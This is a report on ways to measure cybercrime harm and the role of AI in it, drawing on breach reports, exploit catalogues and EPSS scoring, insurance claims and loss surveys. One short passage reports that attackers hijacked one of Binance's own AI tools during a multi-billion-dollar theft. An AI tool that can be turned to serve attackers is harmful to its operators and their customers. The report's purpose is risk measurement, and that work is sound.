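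Australia has had a register of ransom payments since 30 May 2025. Businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of certain critical infrastructure must report a payment within 72 hours, according to the Department of Home Affairs' contribution to Verizon's report. Business statistics can show how many companies meet the turnover threshold, and that number could serve as the denominator for a payment rate. The register does not cover attacks in which the victim refused to pay.

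Estimating the number of attacks from reported payments requires knowing what proportion of victims pay. If 31% pay, as in Verizon's set of 400 cases, 100 reports to the register in a year would mean about 320 attacks. If only 9% pay, as the gangs' own lists suggest, the same 100 reports would mean about 1,100. Neither percentage comes from the businesses that the Australian law covers, and the calculation also assumes that everyone who pays reports it, as the law requires. The government first focused on education and moved towards stricter regulation from January 2026, so an increase in reports after that date could come from better compliance.

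### Which parts of the estimate breach reports can inform

Breach reports are most useful for dividing successful attacks into types. SaferAI assumed in its ransomware model that 29% of the relevant groups enter small companies through software flaws. Verizon's figure is close, at 26% of breaches of organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. SaferAI also assumed that 30% of victims pay, and Verizon found 31%.

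When Verizon's breach report agrees with another source, the two may be counting some of the same cases. The report's contributors include Sophos, whose survey supplied SaferAI's damage figures; Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs; the FBI's complaint centre; the UK's data protection regulator; the insurer Coalition; and Anthropic. Agreement between the report and any of these organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

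A method's share of breaches can also differ from its share of attempts. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts through software flaws, of which 10% succeed, and 500 attempts by phishing, of which 2% succeed. Each method produces ten breaches, half of the total, although five sixths of the attempts were phishing. Using breach shares to estimate attempts would therefore greatly understate phishing.

A breach report gives only a minimum for the frequency of successful attacks, and a survey is better where one exists. Neither can separate the three factors behind that frequency. Breach records count victims, so 100 breaches could be the work of one gang or 50. Verizon does roughly estimate the size of one group of offenders, North Koreans who use stolen identities to get remote IT jobs, but it does this by tracing identities, not by counting breaches. It divides about 15,000 possible stolen identities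 by the three to five that each person typically uses, which gives 3,000 to 5,000 people.

Breach reports include too few failed attacks to show the number of attempts or the success rate. However, Verizon publishes click rates from simulated phishing campaigns, which companies run to test their staff. The median was 1.4% by email and about 2% by phone or text message, though the second figure comes from only 35 campaigns. A click is only one step in an attack, and employees at companies that run these tests may be more alert than others.

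Breach reports contain some evidence on damage, but an estimate of total harm needs the average payment rather than the median. Verizon reported a median ransom payment of $139,875, far below the average of $550,000 that SaferAI used. Much of the gap could arise because ransoms are heavy-tailed, with rare, very large payments raising the average. If nine victims pay $100,000 each and a tenth pays $5 million, the median is $100,000 and the average is $590,000. Multiplying the median by ten gives $1 million, but the victims paid $5.9 million.

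The breach records are also a poor guide to AI's contribution. Verizon's figures on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic's records of accounts it acted against, rather than from breaches. Verizon acknowledges in its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that the data predate the latest advanced models. The 2027 edition will cover incidents from November 2025 to October 2026, when attackers had access to much stronger AI.

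## Statistics on exploited software vulnerabilities

Verizon's latest breach data end in October 2025. Records of attacks on software flaws are available sooner, some within hours, so they might give early warning that AI is helping attackers. But they count flaws and attempted attacks, not victims or losses.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner doesn't allow, such as running the attacker's own code. Whoever discovers one can report it, sell it or use it. A vendor that learns of the flaw usually writes a patch, and the flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list. Attackers can then study the entry and the patch, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and scan the internet for unpatched machines. Some attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, which is called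 a zero-day attack.

The CVE list had more than 351,000 entries by May 2026, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). An entry shows only that somebody found and reported a flaw, and attackers never exploit most listed flaws.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, a listed flaw must have a CVE number, affect systems that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a patch or workaround. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of the CVE list. Each entry gives the date CISA listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack.

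The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That evidence came from 79 organisations, and CISA was the first to report it for only 19 of the flaws.

Much of the raw evidence comes from sensors that companies install in their networks and from decoys, which are machines set up to attract attackers. Sensors detect only the attacks they are programmed to detect. Decoys mostly catch attackers who search widely for targets, since a spy targeting one ministry has no reason to attack them. VulnCheck's decoys are real machines running vulnerable software, and recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

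Sensor networks give far larger counts than either catalogue. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports activity against about 12,000 flaws a month. The flaws are both old and new, and the activity includes attempts against machines that were not vulnerable.

### How long a flaw stays dangerous

CISA rarely removes a flaw from KEV, so the list's length is a poor measure of current attacks. Of the 1,526 flaws listed in February 2026, Verizon found activity against 991 in the previous 12 months. Attackers may have abandoned the other 535, or the sensors may have been unable to detect attacks on them. Nearly half of the 991 showed activity almost every day, and four fifths of this nearly daily group had CVE numbers from before 2024.

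Verizon also estimated how likely attackers are to return to a flaw. For about 1,000 flaws over six years, analysts recorded each day how long it had been since the last known attack and whether another followed within 30 days. The chance of another attack fell to about half its starting level after 30 days without one, a quarter after 90 days, and an eighth after around nine months. After about a year, it was roughly the same as for a flaw with no known attacks.

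Defenders now take longer to repair exploited flaws. Across more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully repair a KEV flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of these flaws that organisations had fully repaired fell from 38% to 26%. The number of KEV flaws the typical organisation had to repair also rose, from 11 to 16.

When defenders fix vulnerabilities more slowly, attacks succeed more often even if attackers have not improved. In Verizon's data, 35% of affected installations were still vulnerable four weeks after detection in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. An attacker trying them at that point would have found a vulnerable one about 30% more often in 2025 than in 2024. An estimator who saw only the additional break-ins might wrongly attribute them to AI.

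### How EPSS predicts attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE entry a probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores daily.

The developers train a machine learning model on past cases. The inputs describe what people knew about each flaw on a given date, such as its vendor, its age, the words in its description and whether exploit code was public. The model learns to predict whether sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the following 30 days, and then scores current flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* describes the first version, which predicted activity over a year, as simple enough for a spreadsheet. That version had 16 variables, while the third had about 1,500.

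EPSS does not use past attacks on a flaw as an input. When its developers tried including them, the model gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, even though the sensors had probably missed attacks on some of these flaws. EPSS can therefore give a modest score to a flaw that attackers are known to be using. Mell and Spring note that FIRST advises users to rely on the direct evidence in such cases.

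A method for picking out dangerous flaws has two measures of accuracy: precision, the share of the flaws it selects that attackers go on to try to exploit, and recall, the share of the flaws attackers try to exploit that it had selected. Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, compared it with the common rule of repairing every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. The rule selected about 121,000 of 239,000 flaws, with a precision of 6% and a recall of 75%. EPSS achieved roughly the same recall by selecting about 14,000 flaws, with a precision of 47%.

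Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder, independent test. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, ranked them by EPSS and by severity using scores from 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% of each ranking. CISA added 40 of the flaws to KEV over the next 180 days. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of them, a recall of 40%, while the top 5% by severity included five. Among flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the top 5% by EPSS included three of 11 and the top 5% by severity included four. But so many flaws had the same severity score that the four could have been anywhere from one to five, depending on how ties were broken.

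EPSS had a precision of 0.83% in the 2025 test, compared with 47% in the developers' own test. Most of the gap probably comes from what each test counted as a hit. The developers used sensors, which record attempts against thousands of flaws every month, whereas the 2025 test used CISA's list, to which only 40 of the tested flaws were added during the whole test. The 2025 test also excluded 92 flaws that were already in KEV by the 30th day, so it doesn't measure how well EPSS predicts the fastest attacks.

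For a harm estimate, calibration matters more than precision or recall. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 2%, the expected number with recorded exploitation attempts is 20. Doubling every score would raise that number to 40, but a test that selects the top 5% would have the same precision and recall because the ranking would not change.

The developers released a fifth version on June 15, 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, up from 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. The developers also adjusted the probabilities to match observed attacks more closely. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code. The new version also makes trends harder to read, since a flaw's score could change in June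 even if attackers' behaviour did not.

### How many flaws have attackers used?

Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate how many flaws attackers have already tried to exploit, including those missing from KEV. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), combines a flaw's EPSS scores from the start of each 30-day period since publication:

**probability of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × … × (1 − last score)**

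Each bracket is the chance that sensors recorded no attempt in one period, and the product of the brackets is the chance that sensors never recorded one. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces that period's score in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16%, but its 20 scores together gave a 70% probability of past exploitation.

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of exploited flaws. Mell and Spring calculated 1,006 out of 66,125 (1.5%) for flaws published since March 2023, and 39,925 out of 273,979 (14.6%) for the whole CVE list. Subtracting their overlapping groups from one another shows where the difference comes from.

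| Date of publication | Flaws | Expected number exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to January 2025 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 to March 2023 | 28,315 | 3,404 | 12% |
| April 2021 to February 2022 | 18,314 | 5,381 | 29% |
| Before April 2021 | 161,225 | 30,134 | 19% |

Much of the rise from 1.5% to 29% across about two years of publication dates probably comes from the scores of earlier EPSS versions, which were less accurate. Older flaws have also had more time to attract attackers, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

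Mell and Spring present their totals as minimums because attackers tend to reuse flaws, which EPSS does not take into account. This reuse can also make the totals too high. Suppose 100 similar flaws each score 5% every month, and attackers use the same five each time. The scores are right on average, but after 12 months the formula gives each flaw a 46% probability of past exploitation, for a total of 46 exploited flaws instead of five. Mell and Spring do warn that the formula could magnify errors if it wrongly treats the periods as independent.

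The paper that proposed LEV could not measure its accuracy because no suitable public data existed, and it asked companies to supply some. No test seems to have been published since. For now, LEV is better evidence that KEV is incomplete than of how many flaws are missing from it. The sensor counts also support the conclusion that KEV is incomplete, since they show attempts against about 12,000 flaws in a single month.

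### Time to exploitation

If AI helps attackers write exploits, the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use should shrink. Garrity reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* gives the 2024 share as 23.6%. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help explain how the median and the share could fall together.

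| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited within 31 days rose only slightly, from 38% to 39%. The median fell largely because fewer of the flaws were more than two years old. The share exploited 1 to 31 days after publication rose, as one would expect if AI helped attackers turn published flaws into exploits, but this could also mean that CVE entries are coming out sooner. A flaw first exploited on a Wednesday counts as exploited before publication if its entry appears that Friday, but after publication if the entry appears on Monday of the same week.

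Google's security company Mandiant uses a different measure, the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, which means that the first exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. The average can be negative even when most flaws are first exploited after their patches. For example, if attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 19 and 20 days after theirs, the average is minus seven days and the median is 19 days.

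Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from publication to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. That figure depends on CISA's speed as well as the attackers'. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that CISA processes entries by hand, usually on working days, which can add two or three days after a weekend. The figures of 63, 120 and 5.0 days are not directly comparable, because they have different starting points, end points and sets of flaws.

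### Early warnings and false alarms

Recorded exploitation rose somewhat up to June 2026 but did not surge. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose by 45%. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. These figures predate OpenAI's release of Astra in September, and evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear.

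The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, only because researchers reported many more flaws that nobody has yet attacked. Risk did not fall, because companies face 10% more newly exploited flaws.

Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. That is close to the overall ratio, so flaws found with AI do not appear unusually likely to be exploited so far. But credit for a discovery usually goes to a researcher who reports it, so the sample leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. It also does not record whether attackers used AI to exploit flaws that somebody else found.

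Published exploits are an even weaker signal. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

Several changes could produce a false alarm:

- **More reporting of flaws.** The number of exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list rose sharply from 2024, at about the time that three security firms began assigning many more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been using similar flaws before, without a CVE number to count them under.
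- **Better sensors.** The fourth version of EPSS added data on malware and from software on individual computers. New partners also bring their own sensors, as F5 Labs did with its records of internet scanning. A wider network finds more attacks even if attackers do nothing new.
- **New rules.** In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that makes a KEV listing one of four criteria for how quickly federal agencies must repair a flaw, according to ExecutiveGov. The deadline can be as short as three days, so CISA might become more careful about what it lists.
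- **Less detail on each flaw.** Since April 2026, NIST has given priority in its vulnerability database to flaws in KEV and software that is critical or used by the government, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports. Prediction models that use these details may score other flaws differently.

Analysts can reduce these problems by using a fixed set of decoys and sensors and by observing each group of flaws for the same length of time. For example, they could follow the same 500 products and count how many of the flaws published each quarter attackers exploited within 31 days. If that count doubled while the sensors and reporting practices stayed the same, analysts would have good reason to look for signs of AI in the attacks themselves.

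### Why exploitation counts do not measure harm

A catalogue of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, however many victims it has. Suppose attackers use 500 flaws in one year, each against 20 companies, and 400 flaws the next year, each against 50. The number of exploited flaws falls by a fifth while the number of victims doubles, from 10,000 to 20,000.

Sensor data come closer to measuring the number of attempts, but one automated scanner can set off thousands of sensors, and a single criminal can use many internet addresses. The data also don't show whether an attempt would have worked. Mell and Spring note that a flaw can attract heavy scanning even when every relevant system is patched.

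Every exploited vulnerability adds one to the count, but the damage depends on who uses the vulnerable product. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program with a newly discovered flaw, and 35% have not repaired it when the attacks begin. Attackers get into half of those, and one break-in in ten causes a loss of $200,000. The 175 losses total $35 million. If the same flaw were in a plugin used by 10,000 hobby websites, with the same percentages but a loss of $500 each time, the total would be $87,500.

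## Insurance claims and other records of loss

An insurer that pays for a break-in has to find out what it cost, and it knows how many customers it covers. Its records therefore include the number of events, the number of customers and the cost of each event. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) measures frequency in claims per policy, and multiplying that by the average cost per claim gives the expected yearly cost of a policy. That estimate covers only insured customers and the losses their policies pay for, so it can differ a lot from the harm to the whole economy.

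### Coalition's claims in 2025

Coalition sells cyber insurance to more than 100,000 businesses in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany. According to Coalition (2026), the average loss per claim in 2025 was $116,000, 19% less than a year earlier. Claim frequency rose by 3%.

Most claims came from business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account; funds transfer fraud, in which a criminal gets a company to send money to the wrong account; and ransomware. Ransomware's share of claims comes from Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026). The average for other claims and the whole last column follow from the remaining figures.

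| Type of claim | Share of claims | Average loss | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 31% | $27,000 | 7% |
| Funds transfer fraud | 27% | $141,000 | 33% |
| Ransomware | 21% | $269,000 | 49% |
| Other | 21% | about $62,000 | 11% |
| All claims | 100% | $116,000 | 100% |

Email compromise is the most common claim but looks cheap, partly because Coalition counts transfer frauds separately, even when they begin with a compromised email account. Of the transfer frauds, 52% began this way, and Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts their average loss at £83,000 (about $112,000). Adding them to the email claims raises email compromise from 7% of the total cost to about 21%. Someone estimating what AI-written emails could cost would need the larger figure.

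Each year, the claim rate was 0.47% of policies for email compromise and 0.42% for transfer fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). These were 31% and 27% of all claims, so the overall rate must be about 1.5%, and the expected loss about $1,750 per policy per year.

SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies puts the damage at $815,000 per successful attack. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* gives a much lower average of $302,000 for attacks that combine encryption with data theft, the method in SaferAI's scenario. Using Coalition's average would reduce SaferAI's baseline from $102 million a year to about $38 million. Only 14% of Coalition's ransomware victims paid, compared with the 30% that SaferAI assumed. But an uninsured company could lose more,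 because Coalition's customers get expert help as soon as they report an attack. Many of those customers may also be smaller than the companies in the scenario.

### How policies change the numbers

A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. A limit is the most the insurer will pay. Both can change the recorded frequency and severity of losses, as in this invented example of five attacks on companies with a $1 million limit.

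| Actual loss | Payment with a $10,000 deductible | Payment with a $25,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | No claim | No claim |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | No claim |
| $80,000 | $70,000 | $55,000 |
| $400,000 | $390,000 | $375,000 |
| $6 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Average: $1.3 million** | **4 claims, average $367,500** | **3 claims, average about $477,000** |

The attacks are the same in each column, but raising the deductible removes a quarter of the claims and increases the average payment by 30%. This could be mistaken for fewer but more damaging attacks. With either deductible, the insurer pays less than a quarter of the total loss. An insurer can partly correct for the effects of deductibles and limits because it knows the terms of every policy. It can treat a payment at the limit as a loss of at least that size, and estimate the missing small losses from the pattern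 of the recorded ones. An outsider who has only the published average can't make either correction.

Recovered money causes a similar problem. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds in 2025. A transfer fraud claim rate of 0.42% across 100,000 policies, at $141,000 per claim, gives about $59 million in losses, so deducting the recoveries lowers the total by more than a third. Coalition also reports that 64% of closed claims left the customer with no out-of-pocket loss. The losses in those claims still count as harm because somebody else paid for them.

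Policy terms can affect when customers report an attack, and perhaps whether they do. Coalition lowered deductibles for customers who report transfer fraud within 72 hours, according to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*. The frequency of transfer fraud claims fell by 18% in 2025. Since lower deductibles should encourage claims, the fall is unlikely to come from customers reporting less.

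Exclusions remove whole kinds of harm from insurance records. A policy might exclude attacks by a state at war or losses from a power grid failure, which are among the events most likely to cause severe harm. Even ordinary losses related to AI are not always fully covered. In a survey of businesses and insurance professionals by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five of the insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of these losses, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026).

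Some costs arrive years after an attack, especially when people sue the company that held their stolen data. Coalition published its 2025 figures in March 2026, when many such cases had probably not been settled. Actuaries estimate the costs still to come from how claims grew in earlier years. If claims from 2023 had cost $80 million by March 2024 and $100 million by March 2026, they would expect the 2025 claims to grow by about a quarter by March 2028. A fair comparison between years uses figures taken equally long after each year ended, because the latest year's total nearly always rises later.

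A change in an insurer's mix of customers can also change its claim rate and average claim, even if no company's risk changes. Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue claimed five times as often as smaller ones, and their average loss was $268,000. Suppose an insurer covers 90,000 small companies, of which 1% claim $100,000 each, and 10,000 large ones, of which 5% claim $270,000 each. Its claim rate is 1.4% and its average claim is about $161,000. If 10,000 large companies replace 10,000 of the small ones, the rate rises to 1.8% and the average to about $194,000.

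Average claims can also move in opposite directions for different kinds of customer. Between 2024 and 2025, Chubb's average claim fell from about $215,000 to $142,000 for small and medium-sized businesses but rose from about $619,000 to $759,000 for mid-sized ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). For large businesses it nearly doubled. An estimator who saw only Coalition's 19% fall might conclude that attacks were becoming less harmful for all businesses.

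Companies that buy insurance may also differ from those that don't. They may buy it because they expect attacks, but insurers may require them to have better security. Coalition's ransomware rate works out at about 0.3% of policies, compared with about 0.6% of businesses in the UK government's survey. Better security among Coalition's customers could explain part of the gap, and so could attacks that caused losses too small to claim for.

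### AI losses under other names

Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, published a study of AI losses on November 19, 2026. AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in its current claims data, according to a press release republished by LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026). Allianz considers this ranking misleading because insurers record many AI losses under cyber, crime, product liability or directors' liability. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers are not yet equipped to track AI's role.

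Insurance records can miss the role of AI in a fraud. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after an employee in Hong Kong took part in a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. An insurer could file a claim like this as transfer fraud under a crime policy. The claims handler has to establish that the fraud happened and how much money left the account. If the policy pays the same whether the criminal used AI or a good impersonator, nobody has much reason to find out which.

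Allianz sorts AI losses into four types, and only one of them is misuse:

- **Direct AI loss:** an AI system makes a harmful mistake.
- **AI-related loss:** AI is an important factor in a wider legal or business problem, such as a company's false statements about its use of AI.
- **AI-accelerated loss:** criminals use AI to carry out or expand attacks and fraud.
- **AI-dependency loss:** an ordinary failure costs more because the company relied on AI and had no adequate backup.

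Allianz's most prominent examples of large claims are accidents involving allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Neither involves misuse, so the total number of "AI claims" could grow without any increase in criminal use of AI.

An insurer's total includes losses from AI misuse even when the claims are filed under another category. If AI helped with a tenth of Coalition's transfer frauds, those losses are already in the $141,000 average, and only AI's share is unknown. The total is therefore an upper limit on the insured losses that AI misuse could have caused. Allianz argues in *AI Risk* that AI probably plays a part in many incidents where nobody can prove it. That is plausible, but the size of the hidden share remains unknown, and Allianz, as an insurer, has a commercial interest in companies taking new risks seriously.

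IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* states that AI-driven attacks add $1 million per breach. A difference in average cost between breaches with and without AI would not be enough to establish this. Suppose a breach costs a large company $6 million and a small one $2 million, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If 60% of the AI-driven breaches hit large companies, but only 35% of the others do, the averages are $4.4 million and $3.4 million, a difference of $1 million even though AI added nothing to the cost of any breach. Investigators may also look harder for signs of AI after an expensive attack.

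Even if AI did cause the whole difference, the $1 million figure would be a poor guide to losses at small businesses, because it is nearly nine times Coalition's average loss. It also leaves out any additional breaches that AI makes possible. Before the figure could be used as uplift in damage per success, IBM would have to compare breaches that began in the same way at companies of similar size in the same industry.

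### When a few losses make up most of the total

Allianz found that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim contains early. With losses this uneven, the average depends heavily on a few events. Analysts often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than a given size is:

**chance of a greater loss = (smallest loss ÷ given size) ^ tail exponent**

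A lower tail exponent means that large losses are more common. If the exponent is 1.2, about 6% of losses are more than ten times the smallest one. The share of the total that comes from the costliest events is:

**share of total = (fraction of events) ^ (1 − 1 ÷ tail exponent)**

For the costliest 1% of events, this is 0.01^(1/6), or 46%. The table shows the result when the smallest loss is $10,000.

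| Costliest events | Each costs at least | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $68,000 | 68% |
| 1% | $464,000 | 46% |
| 0.1% | $3.2 million | 32% |
| 0.01% | $21.5 million | 22% |

An exponent of 1.2 is not extreme. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) reports that the richest 1% of US households hold about 33% of the wealth, while losses in a 2007 phishing survey were so uneven that the top 1% of victims would account for 59% of the total. The paper writes the exponent differently, so 1.2 here corresponds to 2.2 in its formula.

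In the example, the true average is $60,000, but half of all losses are below $18,000. If an analyst has records of 100 losses, there is a 37% chance that none of them comes from the costliest 1%. The average of such a sample would typically be about $32,000. A single loss of $21.5 million in the records, on the other hand, would add $215,000 to the average. The analyst's estimate could therefore be far too low or far too high even if the analyst made no mistakes.

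The exponent is hard to estimate because it depends on the rare events. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the true average from $60,000 to $110,000, and at 1 or below the formula gives no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, since a thief can't take more than the victim has, but the ceiling can be very high.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how much one large loss can raise an average. Coalition's claim rate and average loss imply roughly 1,500 claims and $180 million in losses for the year. The attack cost £1.9 billion (about $2.6 billion), 14 times as much. Adding it to Coalition's claims would raise the average loss from $116,000 to about $1.8 million. The British government also arranged a £1.7 billion emergency loan for the carmaker and its suppliers, according to World Finance's *Cybercrime emerges from the dark web*. Adding the loan to the loss would count the same damage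 twice, because the loan helped the companies survive that damage.

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, 2026). They hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools during the theft. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). How this theft is classified could therefore change a year's total for AI misuse losses by billions of dollars.

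### Surveys of losses

Surveys can reach victims who have no insurance, but large losses distort their estimates even more. Florêncio and Herley consider a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Understatements can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

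Researchers discarded two of nearly 5,000 responses to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, including a claimed loss of $999,999 from the theft of intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total loss, roughly tripling it. The commission's estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Identity theft probably did not change by that much in those years.

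Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes. Only about 39 people in the 2006 survey had suffered fraud involving new accounts, so the estimate for that crime rested on their answers. Victims may also be more willing than others to take part. If they are five times as likely to respond, a survey of a rare crime will overstate the share of victims about fivefold.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should trust the cybercrime loss surveys they examined, but better designs exist. The US central bank's survey of household wealth combined a general sample of 3,824 households with another 438 from the wealthiest groups, because a few rich families own so much of the wealth. A cybercrime survey could likewise add an extra sample of large companies, and check the biggest losses against invoices or bank records.

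### GovAI's estimate of global damage

Estimates of the global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. One of the best known is Cybersecurity Ventures' prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, reported in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025). *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI study, reviews 27 estimates, 20 of which its researchers calculated from other organisations' data. It rejects the largest, which came from the research organisation RAND and reached $22.5 trillion. RAND had modelled potential rather than actual damage, and one of its models treated every asset, even cornfields, as exposed.

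Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines three independent sources:

| Part of the estimate | Source | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and response costs of businesses and public bodies | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | About $200 billion |
| Money stolen from individuals | US survey of about 10,000 adults | About $200 billion |
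| Spending on prevention | Half of global spending on cybersecurity | About $100 billion |

For businesses, the researchers started with the 2025 edition of the UK survey, which found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost these victims £8,260 on average. Averaged across all businesses, this is about $726 each. The researchers tripled that figure to allow for other incidents in the same year, then multiplied it by 1.4 million businesses and by 1.8 to include the public sector. They then multiplied by 32, because the world economy is about 32 times the size of the UK's. The result is about $180 billion, which they rounded up.

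The multiplier of 3 is a judgement. The researchers calculated that affected businesses experience about 20 attacks a year, so the multiplier could be anything from 1, if only the worst attack does damage, to 20, if all are equally bad. They chose a low value because the worst attack probably causes most of the harm. The average cost is also uncertain, because fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost data.

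For individuals, the US survey found an average loss of $49 per adult in 2020 from six kinds of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted this for inflation and divided it by 30%, the six kinds' share of cybercrimes against individuals. They then scaled the result to all US adults and to the world economy. By 2024, however, the six kinds made up only 14% of such crimes in FBI complaints. The researchers list that figure among their inputs but use 30% in the calculation. Using 14% would raise individual losses from about $200 billion to more than $440 billion, and the total to about $740 billion.

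Florêncio and Herley's warning applies here too. Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of the $49 average loss per adult, but only 1.08% of respondents, about 108 people, had lost money to it. If every respondent counts equally, one false answer of $50,000 would add about $5 to that average. Scaled up, that $5 becomes about $21 billion, a tenth of the estimate for individuals worldwide.

The researchers exclude harms that are difficult to price, such as stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, psychological trauma and threats to national security. They also exclude indirect costs, which include revenue lost while a business can't operate. Much of the damage at Jaguar Land Rover came from halted production, so the estimate is weakest for some of the largest losses. The estimate does include spending on prevention, which is not damage from successful attacks. The $400 billion figure,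 which omits that spending, is the better comparison for the four-factor formula. Even this figure is not strictly a baseline, because some criminals were already using AI when UK businesses answered the survey.

Lukosiute and colleagues compare their total with the $100 billion in damage that some AI companies have used as a threshold for catastrophic harm. A 20% increase in cybercrime would reach that threshold, or a 25% increase if the total excludes prevention. But a rise from $500 billion to $600 billion would be far too small to detect when the plausible range is $900 billion wide. The researchers instead recommend tracking specific signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware and changes in how many workers fraud operations employ, and asking a standing panel of experts to assess those signs together.

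## Abuse reports from AI providers

Insurers and breach investigators know what an attack did but seldom learn whether the attacker used AI. AI providers can see from their logs how people used a model, but they rarely learn what harm followed. Several providers publish reports on the misuse they find, which could help an estimator count actors and attempts, the two factors with the weakest records elsewhere. The reports are useful for this only if the estimator knows how much of the misuse they cover.

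### From a suspicious request to a published case

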